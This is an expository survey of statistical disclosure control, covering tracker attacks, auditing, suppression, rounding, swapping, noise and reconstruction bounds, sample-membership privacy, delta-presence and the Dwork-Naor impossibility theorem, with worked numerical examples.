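Suppose a database holds the salaries of 100 people, 50 of them men, and answers only for groups of 10 to 90. The questioner has a description, C, that fits one woman and nobody else. He uses the 50 men as his padding group, T, and asks for the number of people and the total salaries in four groups:

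| Group | People | Total salaries |
|---|---|---|
| T (the men) | 50 | $2,400,000 |
| Not T (everyone else) | 50 | $2,000,000 |
| C or T | 51 | $2,461,000 |
| C or not T | 50 | $2,000,000 |

All four groups are well within the permitted range. Together, T and not T include everyone once, so adding their results gives 100 people with total salaries of $4,400,000. "C or T" and "C or not T" together also include everyone, but they include the target twice because she belongs to both. Their counts add up to 101, one more than 100, which confirms that C fits one person. Their salaries add up to $4,461,000, and subtracting $4,400,000 leaves her salary, $61,000.

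The same calculation works if the target is a man, but the extra person then appears in the group "C or not T". The questioner needs only two new groups for each new target, since he already has the answers for T and not T. He can also find statistics for a group that is too large for the system to answer questions about, by applying the method to the people outside it.

T must contain at least 2*k* people and at most *n* − 2*k*. In the example, any group of 20 to 80 people would do. Because T has at most 80 members, adding a forbidden group of fewer than 10 keeps the total under 90. T also has at least 20 members, so at most 80 people are outside it, and adding the forbidden group to them keeps that total under 90 too.

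No group can meet this condition if *k* is more than a quarter of the database. An administrator might therefore raise the minimum to 30 and answer only for groups of 30 to 70. Denning and colleagues showed that two padding groups, one inside the other, can defeat this rule. Suppose U is a group of 60 people, and T is a group of 30 of them. If the target is outside U, the questioner adds the 60 in U to the 31 in "C or T", then subtracts the 30 in T and the 60 members of U who are not the target, which leaves 1. This double tracker can work until *k* exceeds a third of the database. At that point the system refuses about two-thirds of all possible group sizes, but a questioner can still often find a tracker for a particular person.

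Suitable padding groups are common. Denning and colleagues proved that one always exists if *k* is at most a quarter of the database and the records fall into at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes (21 in the example). Schlörer calculated that if all values of each characteristic are equally common, often more than 99 percent of the possible groups would work. A questioner could then find one by guessing. Variety among the records makes a database more useful to researchers but also makes trackers more likely to exist.

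A questioner who uses the general tracker still needs auxiliary information. The tracker gives him the salary of whoever fits description C, but he must know from elsewhere that the description fits his target and that her record is in the database. Denning and colleagues concluded that no system could keep individual records completely secret while giving exact statistics for any group a user defined.

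### Limiting overlap and auditing past queries

The tracker depends on groups that differ by one person, so a system might refuse questions about groups that overlap too much. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton studied this defence in *Secure Databases* (1979). They began with an invented list of nine political contributors, classified by industry, party, region and favouritism from the administration. The system gives only the total contributed in each category, and every category contains three contributors. The twelve totals are enough to work out what each person gave, including the $60,000 from one Democratic steel contributor.

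They then considered a system that answers only for groups of exactly *k* people, no two of which may share more than a fixed number of members. If groups have ten members and any two may share only one, a questioner who knows nobody's value beforehand needs at least ten queries. The first query covers ten people, and the questioner must include nine of them in other queries to cancel them out. Each later query can include only one of the nine, so at least nine more queries are needed.

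A questioner can find one person's value with nineteen queries. He arranges 90 other people in a grid of nine rows and ten columns, then asks for the total of each row and the total of each column with the target added. Every group has ten members, and no two groups share more than one. The column totals together include the 90 people once and the target ten times, so subtracting the row totals leaves ten times the target's value.

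This attack, like the solution for Emil, requires the questioner to know exactly who is in each group. Dobkin and colleagues took the complexity of such methods as evidence that it would be hard to tell whether a series of simple queries could compromise a database. They also found the bound encouraging, because a system that limits both the overlap and the number of queries can be secure.

A limit on overlap is very restrictive in practice. A system that has given the total salary of all employees could not then give the total for men or for women, since both groups lie entirely within the first. Denning and Schlörer thought this made the method useless for statistical studies. The system must also compare each new question with every earlier one. Two users can still get around the limit by dividing the questions of an attack between them.

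Auditing is more selective. The system records every answer it has given a user and refuses a new one only if the user could combine it with earlier answers to find an individual's value. Denning and Schlörer credit the idea to Fellegi, who did not suggest a practical way to carry it out. In 1982 Francis Chin and Gultekin Özsoyoğlu published the audit expert, a method for totals. It stores the user's knowledge as a matrix like the one for the shop, with a column for each person and a row for each independent total. If a new answer would let the user produce a row with a single nonzero entry, the system refuses to give it.

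The audit expert's processing time for each new query grows with the square of the number of records, so it suits only small databases. It stops users from finding exact values but not from estimating them closely, and it cannot detect collusion or account for what a user has learned elsewhere. Answering an unimportant query early on may force the system to refuse an important one later. Finding the largest set of statistics that the system could safely release is NP-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems have no fast general solution.

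### Hiding cells and altering numbers

Agencies that print tables can choose in advance which figures to withhold. This method, cell suppression, usually requires them to withhold more than the sensitive figures. *Inference Control*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, gives the example of a university that publishes average marks for each combination of major and minor subject. Only two students combine a major in geology with a minor in chemistry, so either could work out the other's mark from their average. The university hides that average, but a reader who knows the average for everyone with a chemistry minor can recover it from the other cells in the row. The university must therefore also hide a second cell in the row, another in the geology column, and the fourth cell that completes the rectangle. These three extra cells contain the results of 68 other students.

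With this complementary suppression, which the chapter credits to Dalenius, protecting one cell in a table with *m* dimensions generally means hiding 2<sup>*m*</sup> − 1 others, or 31 in a table with five. Readers can still use the published figures to calculate a range for each hidden one, and that range may be narrow. Suppression also suits a fixed set of tables much better than a database whose records change, because each change may require a new pattern of hidden cells.

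Rounding keeps all the cells but makes them less exact. Fellegi and Phillips showed that ordinary rounding to the nearest multiple of five can fail completely. Suppose an agency publishes this rounded table:

| | Column A | Column B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A published 0 stands for at most 2, and a published 5 for a number from 3 to 7. Both cells in column A are published as 0, so the column contains at most 4 people. Column B's total is also published as 0, so it contains at most 2, and the whole table at most 6. Each row total is published as 5, so each row contains at least 3 people, and the two rows together at least 6. The true total is therefore exactly 6, and the only possible entries are 2 in both cells of column A and 1 in both cells of column B.

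The random rounding that Statistics Canada used for its 1971 census avoided this problem. The probabilities of rounding up and down were set so that the result was correct on average. For example, a count of 57 became 60 with probability two-fifths and 55 with probability three-fifths. Since a reader did not know whether each number had been rounded up or down, the reasoning about the table above would not work.

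Statistics Canada rounded totals separately from the cells to keep errors small, so rows and columns often no longer added up. It adjusted amounts to preserve averages, so if three people had earned $33,003 in total, the published figures would show either five people earning $55,005 in total or nobody earning anything. It calculated percentages from the rounded figures, because true percentages of 80 and 20 in a row with a rounded total of 5 would reveal counts of 4 and 1.

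Random rounding would disrupt the general tracker, though not necessarily for long. The count of 51 for "C or T" would become 50 or 55, while the three counts of 50 would stay the same, so the questioner would calculate that C contained either nobody or five people. The result would still be correct on average, so if the system rounded each new group independently, a questioner could repeat the attack with different padding groups and average the results. By a rough calculation, a few hundred groups would usually be enough to tell whether C contained nobody or one person. Repeating one question would not help if the system always rounded the same group in the same way.

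Data swapping, which Dalenius and Reiss proposed in 1978, alters the records themselves. Fienberg and McIntyre illustrate it with seven records, each with three yes-or-no characteristics, X, Y and Z. Only the fifth person has all three. Swapping the X values of the first and fifth people, and of the fourth and seventh, leaves every table of two characteristics unchanged. A reader of those tables cannot tell whether the fifth person has X, because the original and swapped records fit them equally well.

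Dalenius and Reiss considered a value protected if at least one other set of records would produce the same tables but give that person a different value. Anna's wage was protected in the same way, because two sets of wages fitted the shop's totals. An agency that releases only tables need only show that suitable swaps exist, not carry them out. Fienberg and McIntyre found many of the proofs unclear and could not verify the theoretical results, but thought the approach influential because it treated disclosure as a matter of probability and specified which statistics the swaps had to preserve.

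Finding exact swaps in a large file is computationally impractical. Reiss later proposed approximate swaps, but Adam and Wortmann report that they could cause errors of up to 50 percent in some cases. Swapping also works poorly for a database that changes and has other uses, such as a hospital's, because doctors need the true values. The US Census Bureau adopted a looser version for the 1990 census, exchanging similar households between census blocks without saying how many it had moved. In 2000 it chose the most recognizable households for swapping.

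### Answers from random subsamples

In *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (1980), Dorothy Denning argued that earlier controls failed because the questioner could choose exactly which records contributed to an answer. She proposed that the system calculate each answer from a random sample of the matching records, leaving out perhaps one in sixteen. The wording of the query determines the sample, so repeating a question word for word produces the same answer.

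The resulting errors are small for large groups. If each record has a 15 in 16 chance of selection, the typical error in a group's estimated size is less than 1 percent once the group has more than about 670 members. But a tracker subtracts large numbers to find a very small one, so even small percentage errors in the large numbers produce a large percentage error in the result. Denning tried 50 tracker attacks on each of several simulated databases. The average error in the estimated frequency was more than twice the true value in a database of 100 records, and more than seven times the true value in one of 1,000.

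Very small groups still need protection, because a single matching record will usually be in the sample. A questioner can also reword a query, for example by adding "or pregnant men", to get a different sample of the same group, and then average the answers. Estimating the size of a group of 100 to within one person would take about 100 such queries if the system included 15 out of every 16 records, and 1,500 if it included half.

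Estimating a salary takes many more queries. Denning calculated that a questioner using a tracker that covers half of a database of 20,000 people would need more than 85,000 estimates, even with 15 in 16 records included. She thought this enough to defeat someone working by hand, but acknowledged that a computer might generate the queries. The system could recognize some equivalent queries by checking which records they match, but not a set of queries that divides the same group in different ways. To catch these, she suggested monitoring users for suspicious patterns.

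By 1983 Denning and Schlörer thought that simple restrictions combined with small alterations to the answers could provide acceptable security for many applications. Adam and Wortmann were more cautious in 1989. They compared the published methods on security, accuracy, cost and other criteria, and found none that prevented both exact disclosure and partial disclosure, in which a user obtains a good estimate instead of the exact value. Four methods that altered data or answers, including random-sample queries, could prevent exact disclosure and let an administrator control partial disclosure, but some distorted the statistics or failed for groups of one person or none.

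Adam and Wortmann recommended combining methods. They agreed with Dalenius that researchers should stop trying to eliminate disclosure, which he had argued was "possible only by elimination of statistics". In their view, a system should make users collect many answers before they could estimate anyone's value closely. They left the administrator to decide how many, and had no general rule for how inaccurate the answers needed to be.

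### How much noise many answers need

*Revealing information while preserving privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) supplied such a rule for a simplified database. Each of *n* people has one secret value, 0 or 1, which might record whether they have a disease. The questioner can choose any group and ask how many of its members have a 1. The system deliberately adds a small error, called noise, of at most *E* to each answer.

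Small errors do not protect people against a questioner with unlimited time. Suppose he asks how many people in every possible group have a 1, then finds any list of 0s and 1s that agrees with every answer to within *E*. Consider the group of people who truly have a 1 but have a 0 on his list. The correct count for this group is its full size, and the count from his list is zero. Both counts are within *E* of the system's answer, so the group has at most 2*E* members. By the same argument, at most 2*E* people truly have a 0 but have a 1 on his list, so he is wrong about at most 4*E* people in total. With errors of no more than 4, as in random rounding to multiples of five, he would be wrong about at most 16 people in a database of 10,000.

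Nobody could ask about every group, because even 100 people form more than 10³⁰ groups. Dinur and Nissim proved that far fewer questions are enough if the errors in the answers are small compared with the square root of *n*, the number of people. The questioner asks about randomly chosen groups, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than *n*. The questioner then looks for values between 0 and 1 that are consistent with all the answers, using linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many inequalities at once. Rounding each one to 0 or 1 gives the correct value for almost everybody. For 10,000 people, the method works if the errors are small compared with 100, and it takes on the order of a million questions.

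This result applies to a questioner who can specify any group, whereas most real systems let users select people only by their characteristics. But if ten characteristics single out nearly everyone, as Schlörer found in his medical database, a user who is allowed to join descriptions with "or" can still specify almost any group.

Statistics can still be useful with errors of about the square root of *n*. In a database of 10,000 people, that is an error of about 100, which is only 2 percent of a count of 5,000 but would make a count of 50 worthless. Dinur and Nissim also showed that a system can protect privacy with errors of roughly this size, or with smaller ones if the questioner can ask only a limited number of questions.

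Earlier designers had mostly tried to identify the dangerous queries, refuse them and answer the rest exactly. Their systems failed when someone found a combination of permitted queries that the designers had not anticipated. Dinur and Nissim's attack works with randomly chosen queries, none of which is dangerous on its own. Refusing some queries therefore helps only if it substantially reduces how many accurate answers the questioner can collect. A designer has to decide how many queries to answer and how much noise to add to each answer. In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues took up this question with a system that computes the true answer and adds random noise from a carefully chosen distribution, an approach now known as differential privacy.

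## Secrecy about who was in the sample

An attacker who uses a tracker has to know that his target's record is in the database. With a census or a hospital's patient file, he usually does. An agency that surveys only a sample can keep secret who was in it, and statisticians in the 1970s already relied on this secrecy to protect respondents' answers.

Fellegi and Phillips made secrecy about who was in the sample part of their rule for tables of counts. In a table based on a sample, they were willing to publish a count of 1 that their census rule would have treated as a disclosure, if the agency kept respondents' identities confidential and every cell represented more than one person in the whole population. They called the confidentiality condition "very important". They expected the population condition to be met without special effort, because only very detailed tables would break it, and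 sampling error would make those too unreliable to publish anyway.

Suppose the table that gave Joe Smith's age group came from a sample. The municipality has three statisticians in synthetic textile mills, and the sample includes one of them, who is between 30 and 39. A reader who does not know which of the three took part cannot tell whose age this is, but a colleague who watched Joe fill in the questionnaire can. Secrecy about who took part would have protected any other answer in the table in the same way.

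A 1976 US regulation also took sampling into account. The Law Enforcement Assistance Administration, which funded research on crime, ruled that information without a name could still be identifiable if, "by virtue of sample size or other factor", a reader could reasonably take it to refer to a particular person.

### How much a small sample protects

The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology used the sampling fraction, the share of the population that a survey includes, as a rough guide to risk, and thought disclosure less likely if the fraction was below about 5 percent. Someone searching a public file for a particular person can succeed only if the file includes that person, so in a one percent sample the odds against success are at least 99 to 1. Even a searcher who bought all six public files from the 1970 census and could match records perfectly would fail 94 times in 100.

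These odds apply only if the searcher has no other way to find out who took part. The committee warned that he might have another way if an agency selected its sample by the final digits of social security numbers. For example, an agency could draw a sample of about one percent by taking everyone whose number ends in a particular pair of digits. Anyone who learned the digits could then tell from a person's number whether that person was in the file. An employer could do this for its entire staff.

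Many surveys select respondents in two stages, first choosing areas such as counties and then households within them. A searcher who knows the chosen areas can rule out everyone who lives elsewhere, and has better odds of finding anyone who lives in them. Maps of the areas chosen for the Current Population Survey were available, and knowing the areas raised the chance of finding a resident of certain ones from about 1 in 1,400 to about 1 in 200. In its public files, the Census Bureau did not identify any place with fewer than 250,000 people, and for this survey it counted only people in the chosen areas towards that minimum. Even a state with several million residents could fall below it if too few of them lived in the chosen counties outside its metropolitan areas.

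Sampling gives large firms little protection. To estimate an industry's production efficiently, a survey takes most or all of the biggest producers and relatively few of the small ones, so a reader can be nearly certain that the biggest are in the file. *Microdata*, a chapter of a European handbook on disclosure control, warns that researchers may recognize a country's largest enterprises without trying. The Internal Revenue Service had a similar problem with a sample of individual tax returns that identified each taxpayer's state. It released the file to the public only after deleting the groups from which it had taken every return.

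Shlomo (2021), in *Statistical Disclosure Control and Developments in Formal Privacy*, cites a 1988 work by Dalenius for the view that people had "erroneously thought" sampling protected against disclosure. This seems too harsh a description of the 1978 committee, which had explained how sampling helped and when it failed. The Census Bureau continued to rely on sampling. According to Elliot, Hundepool and colleagues (2009) in *Glossary on Statistical Disclosure Control*, the Bureau considered sampling sufficient protection for the long form of the 1990 census, which only some households received, except in small areas. In each small area, it picked a household at random, blanked some of its answers and filled in substitutes.

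### Unique in the file or unique in the population

A searcher who finds a matching record still has to be sure that it belongs to the right person, because other people may share the same characteristics. A population unique is someone whose combination of characteristics nobody else in the population shares. A person may be unique in a sample even though the population contains a hundred others like them. An agency usually cannot tell from its own sample whether someone who is unique there is also unique in the population. To find out, it needs a census or a complete list of some group, such as all doctors.

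In 1972 Fellegi had proposed that an agency make files safe by ensuring that every set of characteristics in them occurred at least twice. The committee considered this unrealistic for files with many items. It also thought the rule stricter than necessary, because a match is certain only if the person is unique in the population. But the rule is not too strict if the searcher knows that his target took part, because he can then ignore everyone outside the file and needs only a record that is unique within it. Elliot and colleagues call this disclosure by response knowledge. The Dutch statisticians Jelke Bethlehem, Wouter Keller and Jeroen Pannekoek considered an intruder with such knowledge in 1990.

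The committee contrasted the search for a specific person with a "fishing expedition", in which someone looks through a file for unusual records and tries to recognize the people they describe. Sampling hardly hinders fishing, because one percent of the US population in 1970 was about two million people and the searcher does not mind which of them he recognizes. Small errors in the data can prevent an exact match with a list but may not disguise a familiar household. The committee did not consider fishing very serious because it saw no profit in it, though someone might do it to discredit the agency. It was far more worried about searches for specific people, where the size of the sample was the main obstacle.

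Suppose an agency gives each resident of a town an independent 5 percent chance of selection and releases accurate records of those selected. A searcher is looking for a woman in the town and knows that she is one of four residents with the same age, occupation and family size.

| Matching records in the file | How often this happens | Chance that she is in the sample | Chance that a given matching record is hers | The same chance if the reader knows she took part |
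|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 0% | – | – |
| 1 | 17% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | under 0.1% | 75% | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 100% | 25% | 25% |

The reader will usually find no matching record. If he finds one, it is equally likely to belong to any of the four, so the chance that it is hers is 25 percent, and the chance that she is in the sample rises from 5 to 25 percent. But if he knows from elsewhere that she took part, the record must be hers, and he can read all her answers.

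In practice, a reader rarely knows how many people share someone's characteristics. Shlomo credits Bethlehem and his colleagues with one of the first probability models for estimating how many people who are unique in a sample are also unique in the population. Keller and Bethlehem's *Disclosure protection of microdata* (1992) developed the theory of uniqueness further for assessing files before release.

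Shlomo describes a later model by the British statistician Chris Skinner, in which the number of people with a given set of characteristics follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events. Suppose the average for the town is four, and the 5 percent sample contains one such person. The number of such people outside the sample then averages 95 percent of four, or 3.8. The probability that the person in the file is a population unique, the only such person in the town, is *e*<sup>−3.8</sup>, or about 2 percent. The average chance that a match is correct is (1 − *e*<sup>−3.8</sup>)/3.8, or about 26 percent.

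These formulas assume that the intruder has no response knowledge, meaning that they don't know who took part. An intruder who knows that someone took part can match that person with certainty if their characteristics are unique in the sample, however many people outside it share them. *Microdata* therefore suggests that an agency planning a public file consider a nosy neighbour with this knowledge, for whom uniqueness in the sample is the relevant measure.

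### Membership as a fact about a person

These statisticians saw secrecy about the sample as a way to protect people's answers. But sample membership is also a fact about a person, and Dalenius's definition of disclosure covers it too. The characteristic D in that definition need not be one the survey measured, so D can be 1 if a person is in the sample and 0 otherwise. A release then discloses membership if it lets someone determine D more accurately than they could without the release.

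In the example of the four residents, the most common disclosure is that the woman was not in the sample. A reader who was 95 percent sure of this becomes certain if the file contains no matching record. If the file contains four matching records, the reader becomes certain that she was in the sample.

Whether one matching record is a disclosure depends on the meaning of "accurately", which Dalenius did not define. If the woman is in the sample, the reader's new estimate of 25 percent is closer to the truth than his earlier 5 percent, so this is a disclosure. If she is not, his estimate has moved away from the truth. In either case his best guess is still that she did not take part, but the chance that he is wrong has risen from 5 to 25 percent, so his knowledge gain is negative by the simplest of Duncan and Lambert's measures.

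This derivation is a reconstruction. The committee's chapters on tables and microdata contain no such example, and no author of the 1970s or 1980s is known to have made the argument, though someone may have. The committee usually took membership as given. For example, it defined exact disclosure in a table of counts as something that happens to "a respondent known to be a member of a set".

Many surveys also gave little reason to consider membership sensitive. Chance largely determined who was in the Current Population Survey, so learning that a neighbour had taken part revealed almost nothing else about her. But the Social Security Administration released files from surveys of disabled people and from a survey of the low-income aged and disabled. Learning that a neighbour was in one of these samples revealed something about her health or income. The committee described the files as small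 samples with little geographic detail, and did not treat presence in them as a harm in itself.

### Presence as the secret

In *Hiding the Presence of Individuals from Shared Databases*, Nergiz, Atzori and Clifton (2007) treated a person's presence in a database as the information to protect. They considered files that include only people with some sensitive characteristic, such as patients with a particular cancer or suspected members of terrorist groups. Revealing that someone is in such a file is damaging even if the file contains no other sensitive information.

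They invented a public list of nine people, with names, postcodes, ages and nationalities. A research file contains the postcodes, ages and nationalities, but not the names, of the five who have a sensitive condition. A popular way to protect such a file was *k*-anonymity, which requires each combination of identifying characteristics to occur at least *k* times in the file. An agency can achieve this by making details vaguer, for example by replacing exact ages with ranges.

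Nergiz and colleagues compared two vaguer versions of the file:

| Version | Description | People on the public list | Records in the file | Chance that a person is in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Over 40 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| First | 40 or under | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Second | Postcode starting 47, from the Americas | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Second | Postcode starting 48, from Europe | 3 | 2 | 67% |

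In the first version, all five records look the same, so nobody can tell which is whose. The file meets the *k*-anonymity standard for *k* = 5. But since only five people on the list are over 40, all of them must be in the file and have the condition.

This problem also appears in the last row of the earlier table, where the reader has only a 25 percent chance of picking out the woman's record but knows that she is in the sample. A rule based on *k*-anonymity limits the chance of picking out the right record. Nergiz and colleagues proposed a standard called δ-presence, which instead limits the chance that a person is in the file. Here, that chance is the number of matching records divided by the number of matching people. It must lie between a minimum, δ<sub>min</sub>, and a maximum, δ<sub>max</sub>, for everyone on the public list. The second version meets the standard for limits of one-half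 and two-thirds.

Nergiz and colleagues used an employer's costs to illustrate how an agency might choose the limits. Suppose 7 percent of people have diabetes, and a research file contains more than half of them, or 4 percent of the population, and no one else. Without the file, an employer would estimate a 7 percent chance that a job applicant has diabetes. The estimate would rise to 100 percent if he knew the applicant was in the file, and fall to about 3 percent if he knew the applicant was not.

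If treating a diabetic costs $10,000 a year, each percentage point in the employer's estimate is worth $100. Nergiz and colleagues assumed that $100 was too little to affect a hiring decision. If the release may raise the estimate by no more than one point, nobody's chance of being in the file can exceed about 5 percent. The employer might also prefer applicants who were certainly not in the file. To prevent this, Nergiz and colleagues limited the fall in the estimate to two points, so everyone's chance of being in the file had to be at least about 2 percent.

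They also tested the standard on a file of 1,957 people drawn from 45,222, about 4 percent of the total. For some pairs of limits, such as 4 and 7 percent, no value of *k* met them, because *k*-anonymity does not stop a reader from concluding that someone is absent. Methods designed for δ-presence usually preserved more detail than *k*-anonymity under the same limits.

The main weakness of δ-presence is that the agency has to know which outside information the attacker will use. *Technical Privacy Metrics* (2015) notes that the standard assumes the agency and the attacker have the same outside tables, which may not be true in practice. Suppose an agency counts four people who share the woman's characteristics and releases one matching record. It would calculate a 25 percent chance that she is in the sample. A neighbour who knows that one of the other three moved away before the survey would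 calculate 33 percent.

*Membership privacy* (Li et al., 2013) takes into account what the attacker already believes. It describes the attacker's knowledge as a set of probabilities for who might be in the data, and limits how much a release can change them. Positive membership privacy limits how much more confident the attacker can become that a person is present. With a limit of a factor of two, a 5 percent chance of presence could rise to at most 10 percent, so the increase to 25 percent in the example would violate it. An 80 percent chance could rise to at most 90 percent, because the release could at most halve the 20 percent chance of absence. Negative membership privacy sets the corresponding limits on how confident the attacker can become that someone is absent.

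The designer of a release must still decide which starting beliefs to guard against. Li and colleagues showed that, with suitable choices, their framework includes differential privacy (see *Change in formalism (F)*). Differential privacy requires that adding or removing one person's record change the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor.

### Protecting presence and protecting answers

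Whether a person's presence in a file is itself a secret depends on what a reader would learn from that fact alone. The reader would learn nothing else about a person chosen at random, but would learn the diagnosis of a person included because of it.

An agency that hides who was in the sample only to protect people's answers can still swap or alter sensitive values if the secret gets out. *Small Count Privacy and Large Count Utility in Data Publishing* (2012) considers data in which a person's presence is already known and only certain values need protection. It suggests adjusting differential privacy to compare two databases that both contain the person but give different values for her, instead of one with her record and one without it.

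Altering sensitive answers does not help if the secret is whether someone is in the sample. The research file in Nergiz and colleagues' hypothetical example contained no sensitive answers to alter. To hide who was in it, an agency would have to make the identifying details vaguer, add people without the condition, or release something other than individual records.

Registers of people with cancer or HIV have both problems, because they reveal who has the disease and may contain other private facts. Shlomo describes recent work with Skinner on measuring the risk for such registers. A register does not show how many people outside it share a patient's characteristics, so Shlomo and Skinner estimate this from a separate random sample of the population.

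Differential privacy can protect both the fact that a person took part and the answers she gave. If a release would be almost as likely without her record as with it, a reader can learn little about whether the record is there. Her record also adds little to what he can learn about her answers, even if he knows that she took part. By contrast, the protection that Fellegi and Phillips described lasted only while nobody knew who the respondents were.

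Some official statisticians now use membership to measure the risk of a release. De Fondeville (2026), of the Swiss Federal Statistical Office, measures it in *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* by the largest factor by which a release could raise an attacker's belief that a particular person's record is in the data. The attacker's average success can be misleading. For example, one procedure in the article usually publishes a fixed symbol but has a small chance of publishing one randomly chosen record. An attacker who uses its output to infer who is in the data does little better than guessing on average, but anyone whose record it publishes is completely exposed.

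## Why useful statistics cannot meet the absolute standard

Standards such as δ-presence let a release change an attacker's beliefs within limits. The Dalenius desideratum bans disclosure as Dalenius defined it, so it allows no change at all. In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Cynthia Dwork stated it as a requirement that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn "anything about an individual that could not be learned without access". Dwork and Naor repeated this wording in 2010.

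### The parallel with encryption

Dwork compared the desideratum with semantic security, a standard for encryption that Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined five years after Dalenius's article. A cipher meets this standard if an eavesdropper who intercepts the encrypted text learns nothing about the message that he could not have learned without the encrypted text. If he already knew that the message was either "yes" or "no", he still knows only that. Cryptographers can build such ciphers if certain computations are as hard as they believe.

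Dwork and Naor were at first puzzled that a similar standard could be met for ciphers but not for databases, and they traced the difference to usefulness. The intended recipient of an encrypted message has a key and an eavesdropper does not, so the message can be useful only to the recipient. A statistical release has no key, so the researcher and the snoop read the same numbers, and they may be the same person.

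### Terry Gross's height

Both articles illustrate the difficulty with Terry Gross, an American radio host. Suppose that a person's exact height is a sensitive fact, and that a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. An attacker has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. By itself, this tells him little about her height. Once he learns from the database that the average is, say, 66 inches, he knows that she is 64 inches tall.

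The average height discloses nothing about any particular Lithuanian, and the remark alone discloses very little about Gross. Together they disclose her exact height, even if she is not Lithuanian and has no record in the database. The agency could not have prevented this by checking her record, because it may not have one.

### The proof with one bit

The remark about Gross works because it gives the difference between a secret number and a useful one. This method is easier to analyse if each number is a single bit, 0 or 1. Let *y* be the secret, which is 1 if a certain patient has diabetes. Let *w* be the useful statistic, which is 1 if most patients in a trial improved on a new drug. The attacker's auxiliary information is *y* XOR *w*, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

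| Patient has diabetes (*y*) | Drug works (*w*) | Hint (*y* XOR *w*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the hint is 0, so that either the patient has diabetes and the drug works, or neither is true. Before hearing it, the attacker thought that the patient had a 10 percent chance of having diabetes and that the drug was as likely to work as not. The hint does not change the attacker's estimate for diabetes, because a 0 was equally likely whether or not the patient had it. If the hospital then publishes a trial result showing that the drug works, the attacker knows that the patient has diabetes.

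The argument depends on the attacker not knowing whether the drug works. If he was already 90 percent sure that it worked, the hint alone would raise his estimated probability of diabetes from 10 to 50 percent. Much of the harm would then come from the hint rather than the hospital's statistics. A general proof therefore has to ensure that the useful answers are hard enough for the attacker to predict.

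### The general theorem

Dwork and Naor replace the two bits with longer strings. The useful answers form a list, *w*, of 0s and 1s, and the secret, *y*, is any string of ℓ bits whose disclosure counts as a privacy breach. The theorem does not fix what counts as a breach, so the secret could be someone's income or an entire medical record.

The proof compares an attacker who receives a hint and the release with an imaginary attacker, the simulator, who receives the same hint but not the release. The simulator's chance of success measures how much the hint reveals by itself, so the difference between the two attackers' chances measures the harm the release does. Both attackers know in advance how likely each possible database is, which represents what the public already knows.

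In the simpler version of the theorem, where the release reveals all the useful answers exactly, the proof makes these assumptions:

| Assumption | Its purpose |
|---|---|
| The useful answers have a min-entropy of at least 3ℓ + Υ bits | They are unpredictable enough to disguise the secret |
| With probability at least 1 − γ, the database contains a secret of ℓ bits | There is something to leak |
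| Without a hint, nobody who sees the release can find a secret with probability above μ | The release is not already a breach |

Min-entropy measures how hard something is to guess. If the most likely value has a probability of 1 in 2<sup>*b*</sup>, the min-entropy is *b* bits. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 10 bits, because any guess at the whole sequence has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. A list of a hundred answers can have only 10 bits, if the most likely list has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

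Real answers are seldom as unpredictable as coin tosses, so the proof uses a randomness extractor, a function that turns a long, partly predictable string into a shorter one that looks almost perfectly random. The extractor also needs a few random bits, called the seed, which can be public. A simple extractor uses the seed to choose random subsets of the answers and records whether each subset contains an odd or even number of 1s.

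Whoever constructs the hint knows the whole database. They find a secret *y* and apply the extractor to the useful answers to get a random-looking string *r* of the same length. The hint consists of the extractor's seed and *y* XOR *r*, computed bit by bit. The attacker reads the useful answers in the release, applies the extractor with the same seed to get *r*, and recovers *y*. The simulator does not have the answers, so *y* XOR *r* looks like noise to it. Cryptographers call a string used like *r* a one-time pad.

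The factor of 3 in the first assumption allows for a connection between the secret and the answers. In a hospital, for example, a patient's illness affects the published totals, so knowing the secret could make the answers easier to guess. Dwork and Naor proved that knowing the secret lowers the min-entropy of the answers by at most 2ℓ bits, except in a fraction 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> of cases. This leaves ℓ bits for the pad and Υ additional bits. Dwork's 2006 version had assumed that the answers would remain unpredictable to someone who knew the secret.

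The attacker then succeeds more often than the simulator by at least

1 − (γ + μ + η + 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>),

where η measures how far the extractor's output is from perfect randomness. Suppose the secret is an income to the nearest dollar, up to about a million dollars. That takes 20 bits. To make η one in a million, Υ must be about 40, so the useful answers need a min-entropy of 100 bits. A table of 31 unrelated counts is enough if outsiders can narrow each one only to ten equally likely values. If nearly every database contains such a secret and nobody could have guessed it without a hint, the attacker almost always learns it and the simulator almost never does.

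The theorem still holds when noise is added to the answers, but the proof is more complicated. The person who constructs the hint cannot know which noisy version the attacker will see, and an ordinary extractor gives entirely different strings for slightly different inputs. Dwork and Naor instead used a fuzzy extractor, which publishes extra information that lets anyone with a nearly correct list of answers recover the same *r*, much as an error-correcting code repairs a damaged message.

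That extra information might itself reveal a secret, so the person constructing the hint runs the agency's protection method privately and bases the extra information on its output, which is assumed safe to release. The noisy answers must be right about most of the list and somewhat less predictable than exact answers would need to be. Under those conditions, the theorem covers any method, including swapping, rounding and random subsamples.

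The attack also needs little computing if a secret is easy to find in the full database, because the hint is then easy to construct and use.

### How much the theorem rules out

Dwork and Naor described their attacker as "arguably contrived" because they had designed him to learn from one particular release. Whoever supplies the hint already knows the secret and could tell him directly. Dwork and Naor did not conclude that agencies should abandon disclosure control, and the theorem does not show how often such hints occur.

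Less artificial hints are easy to find. If a man tells colleagues that he earns exactly the average for his grade, they can work out his salary once his employer publishes the average. The 36 beneficiaries whose average payment equalled the legal maximum are a similar case, in which the hint is the law itself. One bad case is enough for the theorem, because it refutes guarantees that are supposed to hold whatever the reader knows.

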